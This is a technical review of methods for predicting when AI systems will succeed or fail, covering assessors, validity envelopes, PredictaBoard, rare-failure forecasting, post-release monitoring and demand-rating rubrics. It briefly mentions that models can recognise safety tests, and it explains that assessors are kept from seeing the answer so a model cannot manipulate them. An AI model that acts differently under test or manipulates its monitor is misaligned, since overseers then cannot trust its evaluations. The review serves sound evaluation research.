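| Requests | Predicted chance of success | Expected value if the model answers them |
|---|---|---|
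| 400 | 0.95 | +300 |
| 300 | 0.7 | −150 |
| 300 | 0.2 | −900 |

Using the model for every request loses 750. Using it only for the first group gains 300, and staff answer the other 600. A company that knew only the model's average success rate of 65% would see that it was below 80% and not use the model at all.

The gain of 300 depends on calibration. If the model answers 75% of the first group correctly, rather than 95%, the company loses 100. If it answers 85% correctly, the company still gains 100, and its decision is still right. Miscalibration makes the decision wrong only when the predicted and true rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For instance, if the true rate in the last group were 40% instead of 20%, staff should still answer those requests.

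The threshold also depends on the cost of having staff handle a request instead. If that costs 1 per request, the threshold falls to 0.6, and the model should answer the middle group as well, because it loses an average of only 0.5 on each of those requests.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects a single accuracy threshold for all systems for much the same reasons. It says the evidence required should depend on how severe the errors are, who suffers them, whether they are reversible and what the alternatives are. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, it recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each. The company can go ahead if the true rate in the first group could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.97, but it should score more test cases first if the range is 0.75 to 0.95.

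### The validity envelope

A threshold selects a set of cases for the system to handle. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues define such a set, the validity envelope, as the largest part E′ of the expected cases that meets two conditions:

V(p̂, E′) ≥ ω

mean of S(p̂, v) over E′ ≤ σ

V(p̂, E′) is the average score in E′ according to the predictor's probabilities p̂, and ω is the lowest average the deployer will accept. S measures the gap between those probabilities and the actual scores v, for example with the Brier score, and σ is the largest gap the deployer will accept. The envelope is the largest set of cases where the predicted performance is good enough and the predictions are accurate enough.

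The first condition assumes the predictions are accurate, so the second is needed to detect a predictor that is wrong. Suppose the company sets ω at 0.9 and σ at 0.05. If the predictions for the first group are calibrated, the predicted average is 0.95 and the expected Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.048, so the group meets both conditions. If the true rate is instead 0.75, the predicted average is still 0.95, but the expected Brier score rises to about 0.23 and the group no longer qualifies.

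Deployers can add other conditions. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a "competence envelope" in which a system's predictions must be reliable and explanations of those predictions must be faithful to how the model computed them.

### PredictaBoard

The benchmark *PredictaBoard* measures how many cases a language model can handle within a given error rate when an assessor decides which ones to accept. It scores models and assessors in pairs because a ranking of assessors alone would favour whichever one was paired with a model that always fails, since that model's results are perfectly predictable. Ranking only the models would not show whether anyone can tell in advance which of their answers will be good.

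An illustration in the paper compares two such pairs. System A answers 66% of questions correctly, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B answers only 50% correctly, but its assessor has a Brier score of 0.029. Always predicting the system's average accuracy would score about 0.224 for A and 0.25 for B, so A's assessor removes about 40% of that error and B's nearly 90%. At error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, B with its assessor can accept more questions than A with its assessor. But a deployer who could accept 34% errors would do better with A, which could take every question, whereas B could take at most 76% of them even with a perfect assessor.

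To calculate these shares, the benchmark sorts the questions by predicted chance of success and rejects those below a threshold, which it gradually raises. At each threshold, it records the share of questions rejected and the model's accuracy on the rest. Plotting accuracy against the share rejected gives an accuracy-rejection curve, which starts at the model's accuracy on all the questions. The main result, called the predictably valid region, is the largest share of questions a pair can keep while staying within the tolerance. The benchmark also reports the area under the curve, for users who have no specific tolerance.

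An assessor may not use the model's answer. This rule avoids the cost of failed runs, prevents the model from manipulating the assessor through its output, and keeps the assessor from depending on the right answers, which are unknown in real use. An assessor may use the model's internal activations from when the model reads the question, so an entry need not be based on the model's behaviour.

The baseline assessors use only the text of the question. The researchers represented it in four ways, from simple word counts to embeddings from an OpenAI model, and trained two versions of logistic regression and an XGBoost classifier on each. They did this for 41 language models, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. The language models were 38 open ones and three versions of GPT-4o, and their accuracy ranged from little more than 10% to about 75% for GPT-4o.

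The questions came from two benchmarks. The researchers divided the 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions between training and testing, and used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult reasoning questions, for the out-of-distribution test.

Most assessors were little better than guessing, and some were worse. The best had an AUROC of around 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. The best reached about 0.15 on an adjusted Brier score, where 0 is the result of always predicting the model's average and 1 is perfect prediction. XGBoost did worse than logistic regression on this measure, which suggests poor calibration.

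The table shows the share of questions the best pair kept at each tolerance. For comparison, it also shows the share a perfect assessor could keep on MMLU-Pro with a model that is right 75% of the time.

| Error tolerance | Best pair, MMLU-Pro | Perfect assessor, 75% accurate model | Best pair, BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 94% | 50% |
| 10% | 22% | 83% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 79% | 0% |

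The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because the model only needed to improve from about 75% accuracy to 80%. Stricter tolerances require the assessor to find most of the failures, which these assessors couldn't do. The best pair also depended on the tolerance. One GPT-4o pair kept 22% of the questions at a 10% tolerance and none at 5%. Another, with the same model and a slightly different classifier, kept 16% of the questions at a 10% tolerance and 5% at a 5% tolerance. A buyer who chose a pair from the results at one tolerance could easily pick the wrong one for another.

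The fall on BIG-Bench Hard may have happened because the assessors had never seen that kind of question, or because there were no BIG-Bench Hard results for GPT-4o, which supplied the best pairs on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 70B was the only model among the leading pairs on both benchmarks. Its best share fell from 23% to 11% at a 20% tolerance and from 5% to 3% at a 10% tolerance, so the unfamiliar questions probably account for some of the drop. The assessors with the best results on MMLU-Pro all used the OpenAI embeddings, while those that kept most on BIG-Bench Hard used FastText, an older and simpler method.

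Even these shares are somewhat optimistic for a deployer. The benchmark uses the scores on the test questions themselves to find the threshold that meets the tolerance, but a deployer has to choose the threshold before seeing any of those scores. Picking the best of 492 pairs on the same test also favors pairs that scored well by luck.

For the pair with GPT-4o, the researchers also printed the five failures with the highest predicted chance of success, between 0.94 and 0.97, and blamed the language model rather than the assessor. But at least two of these questions have more than one correct option. One asks for another way to write 3 × (4 × 7) and lists both 12 × 7 and 7 × 12. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and lists both "Procaryotic and Eucaryotic" and "Prokaryotic and Eukaryotic". GPT-4o may therefore have lost points for correct answers. A few such scoring mistakes hardly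 affect a 20% tolerance, but they can make a 5% tolerance impossible to meet, so a deployer with strict requirements has to check the scoring first.

### Is predictability worth a loss of accuracy?

Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. But a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so they recommend comparing systems on both qualities or using a combined measure, such as the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

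If the value of each outcome is known, expected value combines accuracy and predictability. For example, one system might fail at random on 25% of requests, while another fails on 50% but has an assessor that always predicts which. If a correct answer gains 1, an error loses c, and a refusal counts as 0, the first system is worth 0.75 − 0.25c per request. The second is worth 0.5, because its assessor rejects every failure. The two are equally valuable when c is 1. The predictable system is better when c is higher, and the more accurate one is better when c is lower. At c = 4, the first system isn't worth using. A system that always fails is worth nothing whatever the value of c, even if its assessor predicts every failure.

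The area under the curve doesn't reflect how much harm an error does. It is 0.75 for the random system and about 0.85 for the predictable one, so ranking by it favors the predictable system even when errors do so little harm that the random system would be more useful.

Developers may not have to choose between accuracy and predictability. In the *PredictaBoard* results, the assessors with the highest AUROC were all for models with high accuracy. For weak models, no assessor beat the model's average on the adjusted Brier score, and the most detailed descriptions of the questions made the predictions worse, probably because the assessors had memorised chance patterns in the training data. Among the stronger models, however, higher accuracy went with slightly lower AUROC, so the results don't show that better models are always easier to predict.

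Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could make errors more predictable for people by penalising mistakes on easy tasks more heavily during training, or by training models to decline tasks beyond their abilities. Either method could reduce the success rate on hard tasks, and whether that is worthwhile again depends on how serious an error would be.

### What an average error rate leaves out

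The threshold has to apply to each request separately, because an error tolerance applies to the accepted requests as a group and lets good ones make up for bad ones. In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose the company sets a 20% tolerance because its threshold is 0.8. The first two groups together have an expected success rate of 84%, so it could accept all 700 requests. Its expected gain would be only 150, half of what it would get from the first group alone. If it kept adding requests until the error rate reached 20%, the expected gain would fall to zero.

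*PredictaBoard* uses a tolerance because costs differ between applications, which makes a cost-based score hard to standardise. That is reasonable for a public benchmark, but a deployer that knows its own costs should use them to recalculate the results.

A tolerance also counts every error equally. Suppose 95% of the accepted answers are correct, 4.9% contain an ordinary mistake that costs 4, and 0.1% disclose a customer's private data, at a cost of 1,000. The expected value per request is

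0.95 − 0.049 × 4 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.25

The system would be well worth using without the disclosures but loses money with them, even though its error rate is 5% in both cases. The predictor would need to give a separate probability for the severe failure, but most assessors train on scores of 0 or 1, which don't distinguish that failure from a wrong postcode.

For agents, small errors accumulate. If an agent has to complete 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the whole task only 37% of the time. To reach 80%, it needs a success rate of about 99.8% per step. Agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, in which case this calculation underestimates their success, but one misunderstanding at the start can also spoil every later step. It is safer to predict success on the whole task than to multiply predictions for each step.

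Users can also change which cases the system receives. Zhou and colleagues describe a long-term user of a language model who adapts their requests to its past successes and failures. This can help if people learn to avoid the model's weaknesses, but a person who has seen many good answers may also start to ask harder questions.

A reject rule gives users a further reason to adapt, and the predictor was calibrated on requests from people who did not have that reason. Suppose 100 of the customers whose requests had a predicted chance of 0.7 reword them until the prediction rises above 0.8. If the new wording makes the requests no easier to answer, each still has an expected value of −0.5, and the company's gain falls from 300 to 250.

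### Forecasting rare failures before release

A test set of ordinary size can easily miss a severe failure. If a model discloses private data once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no disclosures. But over a million conversations, the model would make about 100 disclosures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 representative tests without a failure.

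*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to get more information from fewer tests. A query's elicitation probability is its chance of producing a harmful answer. When these probabilities are low, a test that samples one answer per query will usually find no harmful answers, but the probabilities can still show that some queries are much more likely to produce them than others. The method fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a sample, to the riskiest test queries. It then forecasts the largest elicitation probability among the far more numerous queries in deployment.

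The forecasts depend on the test queries resembling future ones, and on the pattern among the riskiest test queries continuing beyond them. The researchers suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. They didn't attach uncertainty estimates to their forecasts, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding when to launch.

OpenAI has tested similar forecasts against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests cover too little, don't resemble ordinary use and are easy for models to recognise as tests. They instead take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. They then count the bad replies to estimate how often the new model will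 misbehave.

In the study of GPT-5.4, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts was right for 54%, barely better than chance. Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files and other things outside the conversation.

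Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI measured how often its models misbehaved on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared these forecasts with the rates in real use. The most common kind of failure was about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, and the correlation between forecast and true rates was 0.65. The errors were 1.86 times as large as those from simulations with a model's own deployment data.

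A forecast that could be off by a factor of 11 can distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but it may not be accurate enough to decide whether to deploy. Suppose the company forecasts that its model will disclose private data once in 10,000 requests, at a cost of 1,000 each time. The expected loss is 0.1 per request, which the company can afford because requests in its first group gain 0.75 on average. But with an error of a factor of 11, the loss could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.1. At 1.1 the company would lose money, so it needs better evidence or a way to limit the damage.

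These forecasts concern rates over many conversations, so they help a company decide whether to release a model, but the company still needs an assessor to choose individual cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulation as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Those other methods are most needed for attacks that no past user has tried.

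### Checking the predictions after release

A deployer can check its predictions only if it has recorded the right data from the start. Incident reports are the easiest records to collect, but they can be badly misleading. Suppose the true success rate in the company's first group is 75%, so 100 of the 400 answers are wrong. If one in five customers who get a wrong answer complains, the company receives 20 complaints. The company is losing money at that success rate, but 20 complaints from 400 answers look like the 5% error rate it predicted.

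*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in two public sources of American data on self-driving cars. California collected reports of disengagements, in which a test car stopped driving itself, but companies tested on different routes and in different conditions, so their rates aren't comparable. The national road safety regulator collects crash reports, but these don't include the distance each fleet has driven, so a company with more cars on the road can have more crashes even if its cars are safer. Some companies also have better access to crash information than others, and several reports can describe the same crash.

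Better studies count the opportunities for failure as well as the failures. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with no human driver, which compared their crashes with those expected from human drivers. That comparison depends on matching the places, roads and conditions. Showing a difference in the rarest and most serious crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

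For a system with a reject rule, a deployer would need to keep at least these records:

- the predicted probability and the threshold for every request, with the time, saved before the system runs;
- the versions of the system and the predictor, including any instructions and tools;
- every request received, including those that the rule rejected, and whatever features describe the conditions;
- a score for a random sample of accepted requests, whether or not anyone complained, with the definition of success and the name of whoever applied it;
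- severe failures, recorded separately, with duplicates removed;
- cases where a person corrected or stopped the system before its output had any effect.

If 75 of 100 sampled answers are correct, the company knows the predicted 95% was wrong. But it would need about 300 answers with the same success rate to show that the true rate is below the 80% threshold.

The company can't tell from the accepted requests whether the predictor is too pessimistic about the rejected ones. To find out, it can run the system on a random sample of the rejected requests and score the answers without sending them to customers. This is safe for written answers, but an operator of self-driving cars would have to use simulation or a supervised test track.

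A deployer needs to check a forecast of rare failures before many of them occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests monitoring the highest elicitation probability among live queries. If it rises faster than forecast, the deployer can restrict the system before the first serious failure and update the forecast of how much longer it is safe to continue. Estimating these probabilities takes extra computation for each query, so a busy service would probably have to estimate them for only a sample of queries.

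The developer or operator usually has the most complete records but also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for transparent methods and, where possible, independent replication, but they don't conclude that self-evaluations are invalid, since nobody else may have the necessary data. A deployer could make its forecasts easier to trust by giving an auditor a dated copy before release, along with the definitions it will use to count failures. The auditor could then draw and score the random sample, so that the company doesn't choose the cases.

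## Can a predictor be trusted where the system was never tested?

A predictor is most trustworthy on new cases that resemble the tested ones. When a case combines conditions that no test combined, or is harder than any tested case, the prediction also depends on an assumption about how success changes with the conditions, which the existing results can't confirm. Predictors that rate each question by the abilities it demands have predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than predictors that work from the question's wording, but both kinds were less accurate there than on familiar benchmarks.

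### New instances, new combinations and harder conditions

Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car on 500 journeys, and tomorrow's journeys come from the same mix of roads and weather. The test results then directly support predictions about tomorrow's journeys, even though each of those journeys is new. More test journeys would shrink the margin of error, and the developer can measure the predictor's accuracy by checking it against test results that weren't used to build it.

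Suppose the tests included winding roads and foggy days, but never a winding road in fog. Or suppose they included only gentle bends, and the new route has hairpins. We can't settle how the car will do by running more journeys like the old ones, or by holding out some journeys from the old tests, because none of them take place in the conditions that matter.

Developers can't test every combination of features a task might have. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes language-model questions by 19 features, nearly all with six levels. Testing each combination just once would take 6¹⁹ questions, or more than 600 trillion. Many of those combinations would never occur in practice, but a general-purpose system will still encounter many that its tests left out.

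### Bends, fog and both

Let w be 1 on a winding road and 0 on a straight one, and let f be 1 in fog and 0 in clear weather. The developer has tested the car thoroughly with neither hazard, with bends alone and with fog alone, and the results fit the formula

log-odds of success = 3 − 2w − 2f

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

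| Conditions | Log-odds | Chance of success | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, clear weather | 3 | 95% | Yes |
| Bends or fog alone | 1 | 73% | Yes |
| Bends and fog | −1 | 27% | No |

The 27% estimate is right only if fog lowers the log-odds by 2 on a winding road, as it does on a straight one. A more general formula would add an interaction term, k × w × f. In every tested condition w × f is zero, so any value of k fits the results equally well. If the car needs to see the edge of the road to steer through a bend, k might be −2 and the chance of success 5%. If the car slows down for either hazard, and slowing down once is enough for both, k might be 2 and the chance 73%.

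Another natural assumption, besides leaving out the interaction, is that bends and fog cause failures independently. Each then multiplies the chance of success by 0.73 / 0.95, or about 0.77, and both together reduce it from 95% to 56%. Twenty test journeys with both hazards would usually be enough to tell 27% from 56%, while thousands more in fog alone would not help.

The same formula gives 27% for a clear road twice as winding as any in the tests (w = 2). But the car may have a maximum steering angle that makes it fail on every such road, and results from gentler bends would not show that limit.

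Decision trees extrapolate differently. A tree sorts its training records with yes-or-no questions and predicts the success rate of the group a new case falls into. Suppose the first question is whether the road is winding. All the winding journeys took place in clear weather, so the tree cannot divide them by fog, and it predicts 73% for a winding road in fog. A tree that splits on fog first also predicts 73%. A random forest averages many such trees, so its prediction is about the same. Trees also treat a hairpin like the sharpest bend in the training data, so their predictions level off where a logistic curve would keep falling. As cases get harder, the tree's predictions will often be too optimistic.

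The formula and the tree fit the tested conditions equally well, so researchers can't use scores there to decide which to trust in untested conditions. They can get indirect evidence by holding out whole tested regions, such as every question from one benchmark, and checking which kind of predictor does better there.

### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales* (preprint 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026) presents 18 rubrics for rating the demands that questions place on language models. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that something similar has appeared online or in a textbook, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need. A nineteenth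 feature, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

Each rubric defines levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 (very high or beyond), with three example questions per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers defined the levels by how many people could answer a question, so that level 4 on one scale would be comparable with level 4 on another. For a question at level l, a group of 10^l people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. At level 3 the group is 1,000 people, which implies that roughly 3 in 1,000 could answer. For knowledge, the five levels above zero correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

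GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with a separate prompt for each scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses the ratings to show that a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Very few benchmarks needed much spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

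A company could use the same ratings to find out how unfamiliar its own cases are, by rating a sample of them and counting the tested questions with similar ratings. If it finds hardly any, the prediction depends mainly on an assumption, and the company should test some of those cases before relying on the prediction.

### From test results to an ability profile

The researchers ran 15 language models on all the questions and summarised each model's results as a profile of 18 abilities. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. They calculated the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted a falling logistic curve to those rates. The ability score is the area under that curve, which is usually close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

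Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science by this method. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had added 500 more copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not have changed.

The profiles also show where training methods make a difference. Knowledge depended mainly on model size, while reasoning models were better at solving logical and quantitative problems, picking out relevant information, and modelling other people's minds. Only about 300 questions tested modelling other people's minds, however.

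At the top of the scale, a model's estimated ability depends heavily on an assumption. The best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so their curves had barely begun to fall where the data ended. The researchers added an imaginary point at level 20, where they assumed that every model fails, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. This is a reasonable way to make the curves fall eventually, but some abilities come out above 5, beyond the tested levels. An ability of 7 is good evidence that a model does well at the tested levels, but much weaker evidence that it would answer half of all level 7 questions correctly.

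### Predictions for new tasks and benchmarks

The study's main assessor, a random forest, uses the demand ratings and unguessability, not these profiles. The researchers trained one for each language model and compared it with the assessors based on word embeddings and on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They held out random questions, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks.

The table gives the AUROC, followed by the expected calibration error. Both are averages over the 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

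| Held-out questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.838 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.811 / 0.024 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.038 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The demand-rating figures come from the final version, except for the calibration error on familiar tasks. That figure and those for the other two assessors come from the preprint, whose demand-rating results differ from the final ones by at most 0.002.

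On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked questions as well as the demand-based assessor, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. It also took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with the assessor's 4 seconds on a laptop chip for each language model. On new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor ranked questions moderately better and was much better calibrated. Calibration matters more there because a builder who has no scores from the new benchmark can't correct the probabilities.

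The embedding-based assessor did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. It had probably learned which words tend to appear in easy and hard benchmarks, and those associations didn't hold in the new ones. The way it was tested may also have lowered its score. When researchers hold out a hard benchmark, the remaining training data are easier on average, so an assessor that has learned nothing useful will predict higher success rates on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. It will then score below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, if researchers rank questions from all the benchmarks together.

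The averages don't show that the demand-based assessor is weaker on reasoning models. In the preprint, its AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for the reasoning model o1. Its lead over the fine-tuned Llama was 0.086 for GPT-4o and between 0.006 and 0.044 for the six reasoning models, so there is less reason to prefer demand ratings for the models people now use for difficult work.

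The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to gaps in the tests. The benchmarks have different demands, so an assessor trained without one of them often faces combinations of demands it has never seen, and too few questions were hard enough to make the best models fail. The researchers expect wider coverage to restore most of the lost accuracy, but this is still a hypothesis. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar material for *PredictaBoard*'s assessors and for the method that profiles a new model with 100 reference instances, so the problem isn't limited to one way of describing questions.

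Much of an assessor's predictive power on new benchmarks seems to come from the overall difficulty of the questions. In the final version, the researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained an assessor on that rating alone. Its AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.699, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama's. The detailed ratings raised the AUROC by about 0.05 and reduced the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.038. This improvement is useful but smaller than the one over word embeddings.

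The assessor trains in 4 seconds, but using all the scales means GPT-4o has to rate each new question 18 times before the assessor can predict success on it. This could easily cost more than letting the system answer the question. An assessor with only six of the 19 features did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, although its calibration error rose to 0.056.

### Capability models

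A capability model predicts success from the gap between what a system can do and what a case demands, and assumes that success falls as demand rises. The simplest form comes from item response theory, the statistical method from exam design. If a system has ability a and a question has demand d, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This gives 50% when ability equals demand, 88% when ability is 2 levels higher and 12% when it is 2 levels lower.

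When a task requires several abilities, the model also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a question requires logic, where the system is 2 levels above the demand and has an 88% chance of success, and chemistry, where it is 2 levels below and has a 12% chance. The ordinary average is 50%, which lets good logic make up for missing chemistry. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 32%, closer to the weaker ability. If one serious weakness is enough to cause failure, even 32% is too high. The choice of rule depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in the task. Someone who can't see a friend's face may still recognise the voice, but they can't work out the boiling point of an obscure compound by logic alone.

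*General Scales* tests this approach with all 18 abilities and the chance of guessing correctly. The most accurate ranking came from a compromise between the geometric and ordinary averages, which had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.838 on familiar tasks. The paper reports the formula's results only for the whole set of questions, so it is still unknown whether the formula holds up better than a random forest on new benchmarks.

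The argument for capability models is that flexible assessors can learn patterns that make no sense. A random forest might learn that a model does better at level 4 than at level 3 just because the level 4 questions in its training data came from a benchmark with generous marking. That pattern would produce bad predictions on a new benchmark, and a capability model would have ruled it out from the start.

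For 17 of the 18 scales, when the researchers selected the questions on which that demand was highest, success fell as the demand rose. Spatial reasoning was the exception, probably because the benchmarks contained so little of it. A flexible assessor trained on those questions could predict that success won't fall as spatial problems get harder. Predictions for new tasks and benchmarks also stopped improving after about eight features. The researchers think this may be due to overfitting, where an assessor fits accidental patterns in its training data.

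Rigid models don't automatically do better, though. Logistic regression gives each demand a fixed effect on the log-odds, as in the formula for the car. On new benchmarks its AUROC was 0.710, compared with 0.747 for the random forest, and for o1 it was 0.607. This suggests that demands interact in ways that a simple sum misses, and that the forest learned some interactions that carried over to the new benchmarks. The comparison isn't a full test of capability models, because logistic regression can learn that a demand raises success.

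Assuming that success never rises with demand is useful even without assuming a particular curve. If fog never helps the car, its chance of success on a winding road in fog can't be above 73%. This gives no lower limit, but the upper limit may be enough for a cautious operator to decide not to send the car out. Many tree-based assessors keep most of their flexibility when builders impose the same restriction on them.

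Even this assumption can fail. A car that slows down in fog might take bends more safely than in clear weather. A longer question has a higher volume rating, but the extra length could be a worked example that makes the question easier.

The final version also cites work by Burden and colleagues that uses Bayesian inference to estimate a range of plausible values for each ability. These predictions can become less certain as a case moves away from the tested ones, which neither a fixed formula nor a levelling tree will show. But the range covers only uncertainty about the abilities within the chosen model, so it doesn't widen to allow for a steering limit that the model leaves out.

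### Profiles for workplace tasks

Employers have a harder version of this problem because most of their work doesn't come as a set of questions that someone could rate. In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues proposed a way to decide which tasks are worth trying with an AI system (*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*). They chose 18 basic capabilities, including types of memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and communication. They avoided specialist skills because, they argued, employers can take basic capabilities for granted in adults but not in machines.

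The researchers wrote rubrics for these capabilities and used them to annotate existing benchmark questions, then estimated the profiles of six AI systems from their results. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability was for their work. A system's suitability for an activity is its profile weighted by these answers. The employees judged only their own work and not what AI systems could do. They know their work better, and it changes more slowly than the technology.

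Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate workplace tasks on the same scales as the benchmark questions. They rejected this as impractical because employees would have to rate individual cases across all their activities, and few jobs have a ready collection of tasks for a language model to annotate. Their scores therefore measure how well a system's strengths match what matters in a job, but don't test whether the system is good enough to do it.

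Suppose an activity depends equally on memory and communication. One system is at level 5 for memory and level 1 for communication, and another is at level 3 for both. Each has a weighted average of 3. If the activity needs level 3 for each ability, only the second system can do it. If it needs level 4 for each, neither can. The averages are the same in both cases because the weights measure how important each ability is, not what level of it the activity needs.

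The study found that the AI systems differed more across capabilities than across model families, and that workplace activities relied on much the same core of capabilities. If so, the weights do little to distinguish one job from another, and a general list of a system's weaknesses might be nearly as useful to an employer. The researchers also checked that their method could recover the known capabilities of simulated agents. This is a sensible test of the estimation, but it can't establish that real systems behave like the simulated ones.

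The scores are meant to help choose tasks for a pilot, much as an aptitude test helps select candidates for a probationary period. A mistaken score does little harm when used this way. The scores aren't probabilities of success and don't distinguish one case from another, so they can't be used to decide which customer's request to give to the system.

### When the rubrics leave something out

Any description of a case can omit the feature that decides whether the system succeeds. For the company that converts dates with a language model, the rubrics would probably give "03/04/98" and "23/04/98" the same ratings, although only the first is ambiguous. An assessor based on those ratings would predict the same chance of success for both.

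*General Scales* gives another example. Two wordings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, but a language model might answer only one correctly. The paper also acknowledges that its rubrics don't fully cover navigation and exclude images, sound and robotics.

Omitting a scale sometimes reduces an assessor's predictive performance surprisingly little. Removing atypicality, volume and unguessability lowered the AUROC on new benchmarks only from 0.747 to 0.731. Yet an assessor using only those three features reached 0.742 on familiar tasks, so they clearly contain useful information. The other scales could make up for most of the loss because atypicality and volume tend to rise along with them in these benchmarks. That correlation may not hold in a new setting. For instance, a task could be long but otherwise simple, and an assessor without a volume rating would then have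 no input indicating that the task might be difficult.

A deployer can look for a missing demand by scoring a sample of new cases and comparing results within groups with similar ratings. If the model converts 99% of dates in one format and 60% in another at the same ratings, the rubrics are missing a demand. Adding a feature for the format would fix this gap, but each new six-level scale multiplies the number of possible combinations of ratings by six.

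### When the annotating model is wrong

Errors by GPT-4o could also undermine the ratings. Five of the paper's authors checked its ratings on 900 question-and-scale pairs, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each pair. After they settled their larger disagreements by discussion, GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The lowest figure was 0.75, for applied science. Independent raters would have provided a stronger test, since the authors already shared an understanding of what the rubrics meant.

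A consistent rating error does little harm, because if GPT-4o rated every chemistry question one level too high, the assessor would learn the success rates for those inflated levels. Inconsistent errors do more damage because they put easy and hard questions at the same level. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the ratings with other models. With DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.739, almost unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it fell to 0.714.

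GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might underestimate the difficulty of questions it misunderstands. The correlation between its disagreements with the human ratings and its failures averaged −0.06. Correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but each scale had only about 50 questions, so it is hard to tell a real effect from chance. It is more reassuring that GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions.

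The scale's upper limit is a more serious problem for predicting performance on harder cases. Level 5 includes every higher demand, so even a perfect annotator would give the assessor the same rating for a question far harder than any in the tests as for the hardest tested ones. The researchers suggest a second rubric that would divide these questions into levels from 5 to 10. This has probably become urgent, since the newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025 and could already answer many level 5 questions.

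### From questions to agents

The evidence for demand ratings comes from questions with short, checkable answers. The researchers excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, and they acknowledge that few of their benchmarks test the interaction and changing decisions that agents face.

An annotator can rate a question's demands before the system starts because the question won't change. But an agent's own actions partly determine the demands it faces. If a coding agent edits the wrong file early on, it has to find and undo the mistake, which may be harder than the original task. A rating based on the task description would miss this. The volume scale would capture some of the difficulty of long tasks, since it measures how long a person would need, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how easily an agent can recover from an error.

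Tools also change which abilities matter. With a calculator, weak quantitative reasoning may no longer be a serious obstacle, and a search engine can supply knowledge that the language model lacks. But the agent must also choose when to use each tool and detect when one has failed. Predictions based on a profile of the language model alone could therefore be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

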